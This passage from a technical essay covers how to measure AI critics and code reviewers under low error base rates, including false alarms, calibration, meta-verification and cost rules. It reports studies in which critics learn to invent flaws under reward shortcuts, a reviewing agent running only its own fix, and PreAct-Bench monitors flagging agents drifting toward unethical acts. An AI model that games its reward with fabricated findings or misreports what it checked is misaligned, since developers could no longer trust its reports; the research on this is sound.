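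In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in hit rates reflected real differences between screeners. The airport's system planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to examine about 3,450 bags to see 100 of them. The standard formula relating reliability to the number of threats fitted the data. It gives about 170 threats for a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 390 for 0.9. The threats also had to be hard enough, because hit rates can't distinguish between screeners if almost all of them catch almost everything.

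Screeners' hit rates on planted threats also predicted their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This supports using planted errors to compare human reviewers, though reviewers may catch a different percentage of real errors.

Some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing projected threats. After correcting for how the images were chosen, the study found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Screeners may learn to look for signs of projection instead of threats, just as a code reviewer may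 learn to recognise clumsy edits.

Planting more targets makes people report more of them, but it may not make people better at telling targets from non-targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared having two people read every image with adding images that always contained a target, which raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with imitation tumours, adding targets increased both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell tumours from other shapes.

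The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe describe earlier experiments in which frequently showing one kind of tool helped people find another, rarer tool. But showing a water bottle in 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, planting typos probably won't keep code reviewers alert to security holes.

A critic with a fresh context for every item doesn't need reminders that errors exist, so planting errors in its daily work only measures its recall. As with TIP, the system has to remove each planted error afterwards, or the test could put a bug into a real product.

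### The share of faulty training data

The density of errors in training data can change the critic itself, unlike the density of errors in a test. If the training examples come straight from the third generator, the critic has few errors to learn from and can do well by approving everything. But if nearly every example is faulty, the critic may learn that reporting an error is almost always right.

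CriticGPT's training data was mostly code with inserted bugs, plus some unmodified code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that critics trained without inserted bugs did worse because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to. If so, we can infer little from the result about the best share of faulty examples.

Although CriticGPT was trained on mostly faulty data, it was more cautious than ChatGPT before the team added its search step, with higher precision but lower recall. Its training rewarded critiques preferred by raters, who were instructed to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. What the training rewards may matter as much as how many examples are faulty.

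No one has established what share of a critic's training examples should contain planted errors. A developer can start with plenty of them, add correct outputs on which the critic should report nothing, and train versions of the critic on different mixes. Testing every version on the same faulty and correct outputs will show how much recall each one gains and how many false alarms it adds.

### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

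Some critics give a probability that an output is faulty. If a critic was trained on data in which half the outputs were faulty, its probabilities will be much too high for a generator that makes errors in 1% of outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes a correction for classifiers in general, based on Bayes' theorem. The correction multiplies the probability of each class by that class's share of the new data, divides it by the class's share of the training data, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

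The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With *b*ₒ for the share of faulty items in the training data and *b*ₙ for the new base rate, the correction is

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds + ln(*b*ₙ / (1 − *b*ₙ)) − ln(*b*ₒ / (1 − *b*ₒ))

When the share of faulty answers falls from half to 1%, the natural log-odds that a given answer is faulty fall by about 4.6. A stated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

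| Stated probability | 30% base rate | 10% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 79% | 50% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

With the third generator, a developer who wants to see only outputs that are more likely faulty than not would have to ignore every output for which the critic's stated probability of a fault is below 99%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so it doesn't make the critic better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones.

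Changing the training mix may not be a good substitute for this correction. Elkan argued in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that rebalancing the training examples has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Those methods are much simpler than a language model, so the argument may not apply to one.

The correction works only if the critic's probabilities are calibrated on the old mix, meaning that about 90% of the outputs given a 90% probability of being faulty are faulty. It also assumes that only the share of faulty outputs has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this case, called prior probability shift, as one in which the items within each class look the same as before. A new generator usually makes different errors, so the corrected probabilities are only a starting point, and the evaluator should check them against labelled outputs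 from that generator.

A written critique, such as a comment that a loop skips the last item in a list, has no log-odds to adjust. A critic trained on work with frequent errors may also write comments that it otherwise wouldn't have written. One option is to have a second model estimate the probability that each comment is right, calibrate those estimates on comments that people have checked, and show developers only the comments that score high enough. The calibration has to use comments on the new generator's work, because the share of comments that are right also changes with the base rate.

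## Measuring false alarms and nitpicks on correct work

A clean control is an output that someone has checked and believes to be correct. Evaluators include clean controls to measure how often the critic reports errors that aren't there. With a strong generator, precision depends more on the critic's false-alarm rate, measured on these controls, than on its recall, measured on faulty items. If 1% of 10,000 outputs contain errors, one extra percentage point of recall adds one correct report, while one extra point on the false-alarm rate adds 99 wrong ones. If 30% contain errors, the figures are 30 and 70.

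### How many clean controls to use

Suppose a critic reads 300 clean controls and raises no false alarms. Its false-alarm rate could still be 1%, because a critic with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 300 correct outputs without a false alarm. If the rate is *f* and there are *n* controls, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the same rule that gave an upper limit on a generator's error rate when a sample contained no errors.

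An upper limit of 1% is not very reassuring with the third generator. If the critic has 80% recall, its precision could be anything from 45% to 100%. The table shows how many clean controls it takes to be 95% confident of a given precision, assuming 80% recall and no false alarms at all:

| Base rate | Controls for at least 50% precision | Controls for at least 87% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 59 |
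| 10% | 33 | 230 |
| 1% | 370 | 2,540 |

If the critic raises one false alarm, the last figure goes up to about 4,000, and with two it is about 5,300.

To get these numbers, an evaluator can run the critic on a large random sample and have people check only the outputs it flags, because an output it didn't flag can't be a false alarm. In 2,540 outputs from the third generator, a critic with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.12% would flag about 20 faulty outputs and 3 correct ones, so people would need to read only about 23 of the 2,540. The critic would also miss about five faulty outputs, but counting those as correct hardly changes the false-alarm rate, because about 2,500 outputs are correct.

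Skipping the check on flagged outputs would be a serious mistake. If a share *u* of the supposedly clean controls is faulty, and the critic has recall *r* on those, then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *u*) *f* + *u r*

An evaluator who treated the whole random sample as correct would measure a rate of 0.92% for this critic, almost eight times the true rate.

The controls also have to differ from each other. Farrag found that 533 pairs of programs in one version of the Mostly Basic Programming Problems benchmark (MBPP) contained only 91 distinct correct programs. A critic that raised no false alarms on them would seem to have a false alarm rate below 0.6%, but 91 distinct programs can only show that the rate is below about 3.3%.

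### What to count

Two critics can make the same number of wrong comments but have very different false-alarm rates. Suppose each makes 300 wrong comments on 1,000 correct code changes. One makes a single comment on each of 300 changes, and the other makes ten comments on each of 30 changes. Both average 0.3 wrong comments per review, but the first has a false-alarm rate of 30% and the second a rate of 3%.

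In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested code reviewers built on 2025 models with 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 that did not. The reviewers averaged between 1.1 and 7.6 wrong comments per review, depending on the tool and model. Zeng and colleagues matched the clean pull requests to the others in size and number of commits, so that a critic couldn't tell them apart without understanding the code. This makes the comparison between critics fair, but measuring the false-alarm rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of ordinary work.

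A third measure is the share of a critic's complaints that are false. This share can rise even when the critic makes fewer false complaints. In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit of AI peer reviewers, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints about 15 clean machine-learning papers from 12 to 9. It also reduced total complaints from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

All these measures depend on what counts as wrong. On a supposedly clean control, a report can belong to one of four classes:

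| Class | Meaning | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The error exists and is serious enough to count | Move the output to the faulty items |
| Trivial | The report is true but not worth acting on | Count it as a nitpick |
| Hallucinated | The error does not exist | Count it as a false alarm |
| Undecidable | The task doesn't settle what is correct | Set it aside and report how many there were |

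One MBPP task that Farrag describes asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A critic that reports this has found a real error. However, the task's own example gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A program that follows the written requirement will fail this example, and the task gives no way to decide which takes priority.

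Zeng and colleagues avoided this sorting by treating every comment on a clean pull request as false. To check that the pull requests were clean, they had a model search each one's discussion for problems, removed those with errors that developers fixed later, and had two people check each of the rest. A critic that noticed a problem everyone else had missed would still have lost points for it, so this rule is likely to understate precision more for stronger critics.

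An evaluator should report the false-alarm rate both with and without nitpicks, because a developer can hide nitpicks with a severity filter, but a critic may rate a hallucinated flaw as severe.

### Prompts that ask for reasons and fixes

Critics often raise more false alarms when they have to justify their verdicts. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each program came in a correct and a buggy version. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked for an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no.

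On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% with the full prompt. Between the shortest and longest prompts, the average false rejection rate across all five models and three benchmarks rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while acceptance of buggy programs fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. For Mistral Small, however, asking for an explanation lowered false rejections on HumanEval from 36% to 31%, and the full prompt then raised them to 49%.

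Jin and Chen also classified the models' explanations for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48%, the explanation was that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that didn't exist, 13% cited an error at a boundary (such as a loop that stops one step early), and 12% relied on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. If the labels were right, most of these false alarms were hallucinated flaws, and a filter for nitpicks would have removed few of them.

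GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Jin and Chen suggest making the critic quote the requirement that the code violates and give a specific input that shows the failure. This would also help whoever checks the report.

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, each from a different company, using the same programs and scoring. The new models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the original models. They rejected 14.9% when asked for a verdict alone and 20.3% with the full prompt. In both studies, the full prompt led to roughly 1.4 times as many false rejections, so it adds fewer false alarms when a critic starts with a low rate.

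Farrag then audited the labels. The tests supplied with the MBPP programs defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed, including 252 buggy ones. Farrag ran all the programs against the strongest public tests available and dropped those that did not compile or whose label disagreed with the result. With Java translations added, the set contained 1,036 programs, 424 supposedly correct and 612 buggy.

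On this set, the six models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked for only a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. They accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with every prompt, so asking for more did little to improve recall. Asking for a fix was still useful when the program was buggy, because 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests.

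The differences between models were larger than the effect of the prompt. With the full prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Stronger models from the same families also rejected fewer correct programs. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The full prompt raised the rate for Opus by only 1.9 points.

Letting the reviewer run code didn't prevent false alarms. Farrag had a coding agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 of the programs. It accepted none of the buggy ones but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which couldn't show whether the original program was broken.

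### "Correct" programs that were defective

A program can pass every available test and still be wrong, so Farrag looked more closely at the programs the models had rejected. At least one of the six models had rejected 135 of the supposedly correct programs under the full prompt. Farrag ran these on inputs suggested by the requirements and by the models' own objections, and found:

- 77 programs had a real defect, including 38 that earlier checks had already exposed.
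- 29 were ambiguous.
- 23 had no defect that Farrag could find.
- 6 kept the classification they already had.

So more than half of the programs that seemed to have caused false alarms were defective. Of the 39 new defects, 28 were in Java translations, many of which overflowed integers or mishandled negative remainders. For 29 of the 39, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect. For the other ten, the rejections were correct, but no model had identified the defect.

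Farrag found 79 defective programs among the 424 that had passed the audit as correct. After this review, the measured false rejection rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7% when the critic gave only a verdict, and from 16.0% to 5.9% when it also gave an explanation and a fix.

The right figure depends partly on what counts as a nitpick. Some programs failed only at a numeric limit, for instance on integers too large for the language's usual number type. A bank would want to know about that, but the author of a small script might not care. If these programs count as correct, the two rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. The table shows what the choice of labels means for someone using the full prompt. The figures in the 1% column, and the 44%, extend Farrag's calculation:

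| Labels | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, full prompt | Wrong share of full-prompt rejections, 10% base rate | The same, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 10.6% | 16.0% | 59.2% | 94% |
| Adjudicated, limit-only defects ignored | 5.0% | 8.7% | 44% | 90% |
| Adjudicated | 3.7% | 5.9% | 34.7% | 85% |

If the base rate of errors is 10%, better labels change the conclusion from "most rejections are wrong" to "about a third are wrong". If it is 1%, most rejections are wrong with any of these labels.

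Farrag warns that the adjudicated rates may be slightly too low because the search for defects concentrated on rejected programs. Defective programs that every model accepted are still in the set and count as correct programs rightly accepted. One such program turned up, a Java translation that all six models had accepted under the full prompt.

This bias is probably small for the false-alarm rate. Even if a tenth of the accepted programs were defective, removing them would raise the rate from 5.9% to only about 6.5%. The effect on recall could be much larger, because each defective program would be an error that the critics missed. An evaluator with a limited budget can therefore measure false alarms by adjudicating only the flagged controls, but that is not enough to measure recall.

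### Complaints about scientific papers

Reports about code are relatively easy to check because someone can run the program. Zubeldia and colleagues had a harder task in their audit of AI peer reviewers, published in November 2026. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and ran twelve reviewing systems on the altered copies and the clean originals. Numerical errors could be subtle, such as a small mismatch between a number in the abstract and the same number in the text, or blatant, such as percentages that add up to 115%.

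The originals were ordinary preprints that could contain errors of their own, so Zubeldia and colleagues didn't assume that every complaint about them was false. A model first picked out the definite complaints in each review and sorted them by type. The check depended on the type:

- For complaints about citations, two models read the cited papers, and a third broke ties.
- For complaints about numbers, a model turned the complaint into a calculation, which the researchers ran as Python code.
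- For complaints about mathematics, a module with computer algebra and unit-checking software tested the disputed statement.
- For everything else, three models from different companies read the paper and voted.

Each complaint was classified as confirmed, false or ambiguous. The table shows results for some of the systems. Skepthical is the researchers' own reviewer, which combines several models with tools for checking mathematics, numbers and citations. Claude Code is a coding agent, here running Claude Opus 4.7.

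| System | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning | False complaints, astrophysics | False complaints, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
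| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of false complaints on machine-learning papers, but it found only a ninth of the errors planted in them. If the evaluation had used only clean controls, the model would have looked like the best reviewer.

The systems generally did better on more blatant errors. The one exception was general errors in astrophysics papers, where the better systems found 69% of the blatant errors but more of the subtle ones (54%) than the clear ones (41%). The subtle errors included typos, which are trivial but easy to see, while the clear ones included conflicts between the methods and the results, so an evaluator can't judge how hard an error is to find by how serious it is.

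Half of all false complaints were about mathematics. Among systems built on leading models, 30% of mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general complaints. A critic could therefore improve its overall score just by making fewer complaints about mathematics, so evaluators should report false alarms separately for each type of complaint.

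These figures are less certain than the detection rates. The module that checked the mathematical complaints is part of Skepthical, so one of the systems under test helped judge the others. When models judged whether a review had found a planted error, they could compare the review with a description of the error, and their votes correlated at 0.90 or more. When they judged general complaints about clean papers, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58. One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody did the same for the false complaints. Ambiguous complaints also count toward the total but not as false, which makes the false share look lower.

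### Standards and rewards that encourage false alarms

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence that people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Participants saw a long series of dots and judged whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similar shifts occurred when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals.

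Raters who label a strong generator's work could drift in the same way, and a critic trained on their labels would then learn to nitpick. This is an inference from studies of how people judge dots and faces, and code reviewers with a written definition of a serious error may be less prone to drift. An evaluator can check for drift by mixing in outputs from an older generator that the raters have already judged, without telling them. If they find more errors in those outputs than they did the first time, their standard has changed.

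The nearest evidence on language models points in the other direction. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested models on long lists of sentences, varying the share of harmful ones from 5% to 50%. LLaMA-3 found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when they were rare. When they were common, it tended to call sentences harmful and got worse at recognising harmless ones. Each test took place within a single prompt, so the results don't show whether a model's standard drifts over time. A critic that reads each output in a fresh context has no reason to drift during use, but it can still learn a poor standard in training.

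Rewards that favour long critiques can lead a critic to produce false alarms and nitpicks. Farrag reports that McAleese and colleagues found longer critiques can contain more invented defects or dwell on trivial ones. If raters prefer critiques that look thorough, training on their preferences may teach a critic to add such defects to its list.

A reward for reaching the right score can also produce hallucinated flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The critic listed the problems in a proof and gave it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

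reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If a proof has a fatal gap in step 4, a critic that scores it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in step 2 still gets the full reward. On a correct proof, the critic loses some reward if an imaginary flaw lowers the score. It can therefore learn to avoid inventing flaws in correct proofs while still inventing them in faulty ones. Testing it on correct proofs would not reveal this, so the evaluator also has to check what the critic reports about faulty outputs.

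### Checking that each reported flaw exists

Shao and colleagues dealt with the problem through what they call meta-verification, in which a second model checks the first one's reports:

1. Experts read the critic's analyses and scored each one on whether the problems it described existed and justified the score it gave.
2. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' scores.
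3. They trained the critic again and multiplied its reward by the meta-verifier's score.

Under the new reward, a critic that gives a proof the right score but invents the reason can receive zero reward. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed just as accurate.

The result is promising, but the improvement is in the meta-verifier's scores, which the critic had just been trained to raise. Some of the gain may therefore come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate. Shao and colleagues don't report how often experts found hallucinated flaws before and after this training.

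Meta-verification can also filter a critic's reports after training. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, because the report gives the location. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. They ran the critic several times on each proof, then ran the meta-verifier several times on each analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted as valid if most of the checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported, or a score of 1 if no run found a valid problem. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

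Such a filter could be very valuable at a low base rate. Suppose a second model rejects 90% of the running example's false alarms and 5% of its correct reports. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and recall falls from 80% to 76%. With the third generator, precision rises from 14% to 61%. The gain would be much smaller if both models tended to flag the same nonexistent flaws.

For code, a program can check some of a critic's rejections. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the critic's proposed fix on the same tests. If both passed and behaved identically, or if only the fix failed, they reversed the rejection. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, with newer models and tests that actually ran, the filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs.

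Many of the rejections the filter did not remove were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the original gave different results on some input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the fix's answer in 57 and the original's in 2. In those 57 cases, the filter had in effect turned the critic's complaint into a test showing that the original's label was wrong.

### When missed errors are the bigger problem

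Not every critic is too eager to find fault. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models notice when a request for a recommendation rests on a false or missing premise. In one case, a shopper wants a pocket-sized accessory large enough to hold a half-gallon water jug. A good assistant should point out that no such product can exist.

Chen and colleagues tested 11 models on 400 pairs of nearly identical requests. Both requests in a pair came with the same background information, but only one had a faulty premise. The models wrongly objected to 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and noticed the problem in 2,176 of 4,400 faulty ones (49.45%). Because the requests in each pair differ so little, these figures show that the models were responding to the faulty premise and not to the topic or length of the request.

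The models had not been told to look for faults, which probably explains much of the difference from the code reviewers. They often filled gaps in requests by guessing. On the full benchmark, they detected 77% of requests that depended on unavailable information but only 10% of those that left out something essential.

At a 1% base rate, 10,000 outputs would contain 100 errors. A critic with these rates would catch 49 of them, miss 51 and raise 54 false alarms, so almost half of its reports would be right. The critic in the running example would catch 80, miss 20 and raise 495 false alarms.

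## Setting the balance between precision and recall

Some critics are cautious, like the models in RPCBench, while others catch more errors but raise more false alarms. To choose between them, an evaluator needs to forecast how many of each critic's reports will be right on the new generator's work, and estimate how much harm each missed error or false alarm would do.

### Projecting precision to the new base rate

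The forecast combines recall *r*, measured on faulty items, the false-alarm rate *f*, measured on clean controls, and the base rate *b*, measured on a random sample of the new generator's outputs. Writing precision as odds makes the uncertainty easier to follow:

odds that a report is right = (*r* / *f*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose a critic catches 160 of 200 faulty items and raises false alarms on 50 of 1,000 controls, and reviewers find 10 faulty outputs in a random sample of 1,000. The estimated precision is 14%. Applying the simulation method that Webber recommends for recall to all three rates gives an interval of roughly 7% to 24%. If the base rate were known to be exactly 1%, the interval would be 11% to 18%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the random sample containing only 10 faulty outputs.

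Once the critic has run on the new generator's work, reviewers can estimate its precision by checking a random sample of its reports instead of using the projection. If 14 of 100 are right, the interval for precision is about 8% to 22%. The projection is still useful before release and for comparing settings that nobody has deployed.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model monitoring an AI agent can tell from harmless-looking early steps that the agent is heading for an unethical act. It pairs each unethical sequence of steps with an ethical one for the same task, so half of the test items are positive. For each monitor, it reports the share of unethical sequences missed and Precision@π, which is precision recalculated for a realistic base rate π, here 8%.

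Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% of the unethical sequences, the fewest of the seven models in the main comparison. About 86% of its warnings would be right on the balanced test set, but its Precision@π, which assumes that 8% of sequences are unethical, is 35%. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that the 8% is a rough substitute, because it is the share of chatbot users' requests that are malicious, not the share of agents that misbehave.

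GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, so its Precision@π is 1.000, reported with no interval. But a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of raising none on 1,000 ethical sequences. With that rate and GPT-5.4's recall of 69%, precision would be 95% at an 8% base rate and 70% at a 1% base rate. A perfect score therefore needs an interval too, especially if it is applied to a lower base rate.

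### How selective a critic has to be

For at least half of a critic's reports to be right, the odds in the formula have to be at least 1 to 1, which means

*r* / *f* ≥ (1 − *b*) / *b*

At a 1% base rate the right-hand side is 99, so the critic's recall must be at least 99 times its false-alarm rate. In the running example, recall is only 16 times the false-alarm rate. With that critic's recall of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be at most 0.8%, and even perfect recall would raise that limit only to 1%.

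Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the general version from Bayes' theorem. If a share *a* of the reports has to be right, the ratio must be at least *a* / (1 − *a*) times (1 − *b*) / *b*. The table gives the required ratio, followed by the highest false-alarm rate that meets it with 80% recall:

| Base rate | Half of reports right | Three quarters right | Nine tenths right |
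|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 (34%) | 7 (11%) | 21 (3.8%) |
| 10% | 9 (8.9%) | 27 (3.0%) | 81 (1.0%) |
| 1% | 99 (0.8%) | 297 (0.27%) | 891 (0.09%) |

Pollanen writes about software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. About 3% of defendants do, so the software would need a likelihood ratio of 32 for half of its warnings to be right. Published studies suggest that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

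Pollanen proves that correcting a critic's probabilities for the new base rate leaves the ratio the same at every cut-off, so the correction doesn't avoid the bound. A higher cut-off can help, but only if the critic's most confident reports are much more reliable than the rest.

### Why F1 and accuracy are not comparable between generations

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes out the dependence, which in the notation used here is

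F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f* (1 − *b*) / *b*)

Applied to the running example, F1 suggests that the critic has become much worse, and accuracy suggests that it has improved slightly:

| Base rate | Critic's F1 | Critic's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.83 | 90.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 0.71 | 93.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 94.9% | 99% |

The critic is the same in every row. One remedy is to compute the score at a fixed reference base rate, whatever the mix in the test set. *Steering LLMs?* calls this calibrated F1.

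The base rate can also change which critic looks better, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows for classifiers in general. Suppose a more cautious critic has 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 30% base rate, its F1 is 0.66, below the other critic's 0.83. At a 1% base rate, its F1 is the higher of the two, at 0.40 compared with 0.24.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The paper compares two judge models that check for policy violations on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and judge B catches 57%, but A also raises more false alarms. B scores higher on F1 and accuracy, while A scores higher on balanced accuracy.

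Collot and colleagues call A the right choice because they want to compare how often different models break the rules. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*, which is larger for A. Someone who has to read the reports might prefer B, because A raises four more false alarms for each extra violation it catches (64 false alarms for 16 violations). None of the scores measures whether the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms.

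### When a report is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues put the price into a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer. If *p* is the chance that a finding is right, the reviewer should look for findings that maximise

value = *p* × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

The saving from a correct report is the loss the error would have caused if nobody had reported it, so the rule needs no separate term for missed errors. They don't publish values for the savings or losses. Suppose a correct report saves 60 minutes, every report takes 5 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 10 through interruption or an unnecessary change. If a report has probability *p* of being correct, its expected value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), or 70*p* − 15, which is positive when *p* is above about 21%.

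| Base rate | Precision | Value of the average report |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 46 minutes gained |
| 10% | 64% | 30 minutes gained |
| 1% | 14% | 5 minutes lost |

Under these assumptions, the critic takes more of developers' time than it saves when the base rate is below about 1.7%. On 10,000 outputs from the third generator, it would waste about 50 hours.

If a missed error takes up 600 minutes, perhaps because it would reach customers, a report is worth checking whenever its chance of being correct is above 2.5%. Checking a report on the third generator's work then saves an average of 70 minutes, even though six out of seven reports are wrong. A team could reasonably want the same critic for its payment system but not for its internal scripts.

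The estimate of checking time matters as much. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing comments that turned out, after an hour's investigation, to be right. If checking took 60 minutes and a correct report also saved 60, no report would be worth making, however reliable the critic. Trębacz and colleagues add that a true comment can have negative value if it's about style, such as one pointing out a typo in someone's private research notebook.

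### The average report and the marginal report

The average can hide both good and bad reports. Suppose the critic's 575 reports on the third generator's work fall into two groups by confidence:

| Reports | Right | Wrong | Share right | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 most confident | 60 | 55 | 52% | 41 hours gained |
| 460 others | 20 | 440 | 4% | 92 hours lost |

Showing developers only the first group turns a loss of 50 hours into a gain of 41, but misses 20 errors. With the second generator, whose base rate is 10%, a third of the less confident reports would be right, so the team should keep them. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes, the team should keep them with the third generator too.

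The opposite mistake is to keep adding reports because average precision is still above the threshold. With the second generator, the critic makes 1,250 reports and 64% are right. Suppose a looser setting adds 600 reports, of which only 60, or 10%, are right. Overall precision falls to 46%, still far above the 21% threshold, but the extra reports waste 80 hours. The evaluator should therefore estimate the chance that the *next* report is right, and stop adding reports when that chance falls to the threshold. This requires labelled reports from each confidence level, especially those near the cut-off.

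### Settings that trade one error for the other

The simplest way to set the balance is to change the prompt. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's instructions from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and found that precision fell as recall rose. Developers can also set their own guidelines for each codebase.

CriticGPT had a numerical control. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues added a search that worked as follows:

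1. The critic had to start a comment by quoting part of the answer, and it wrote four versions.
2. A reward model, trained to predict raters' preferences, picked the best two.
3. The critic extended each of these with another quoted passage and comment, again in four versions, and repeated this until there had been four rounds.
4. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, the search chose the one with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each quoted passage.

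A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more problems but also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. Critiques averaged two, three, four and five comments at the four settings. The team could adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic, but did not know which balance was best for collecting training data. Testing this would have required running the whole data collection separately at each setting, which was too expensive. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than the model alone did at any setting, because they deleted some of its false comments.

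Better tools can also improve precision and recall together. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Such changes are worth trying before sacrificing precision for recall, or recall for precision.

### Repeated and confirming passes

Running the critic several times can also shift the balance, in a direction that depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any pass finds an error. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, use this rule with eight passes. If the passes are independent and each has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the combined recall is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁸ and the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁸.

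The opposite approach counts a report only if another pass confirms it. With two independent passes, recall is *r*² and the false-alarm rate is *f*². For the critic in the running example and the third generator, the choices look like this. The last two columns give the net time saved per 10,000 outputs if a correct report saves 60 or 600 minutes:

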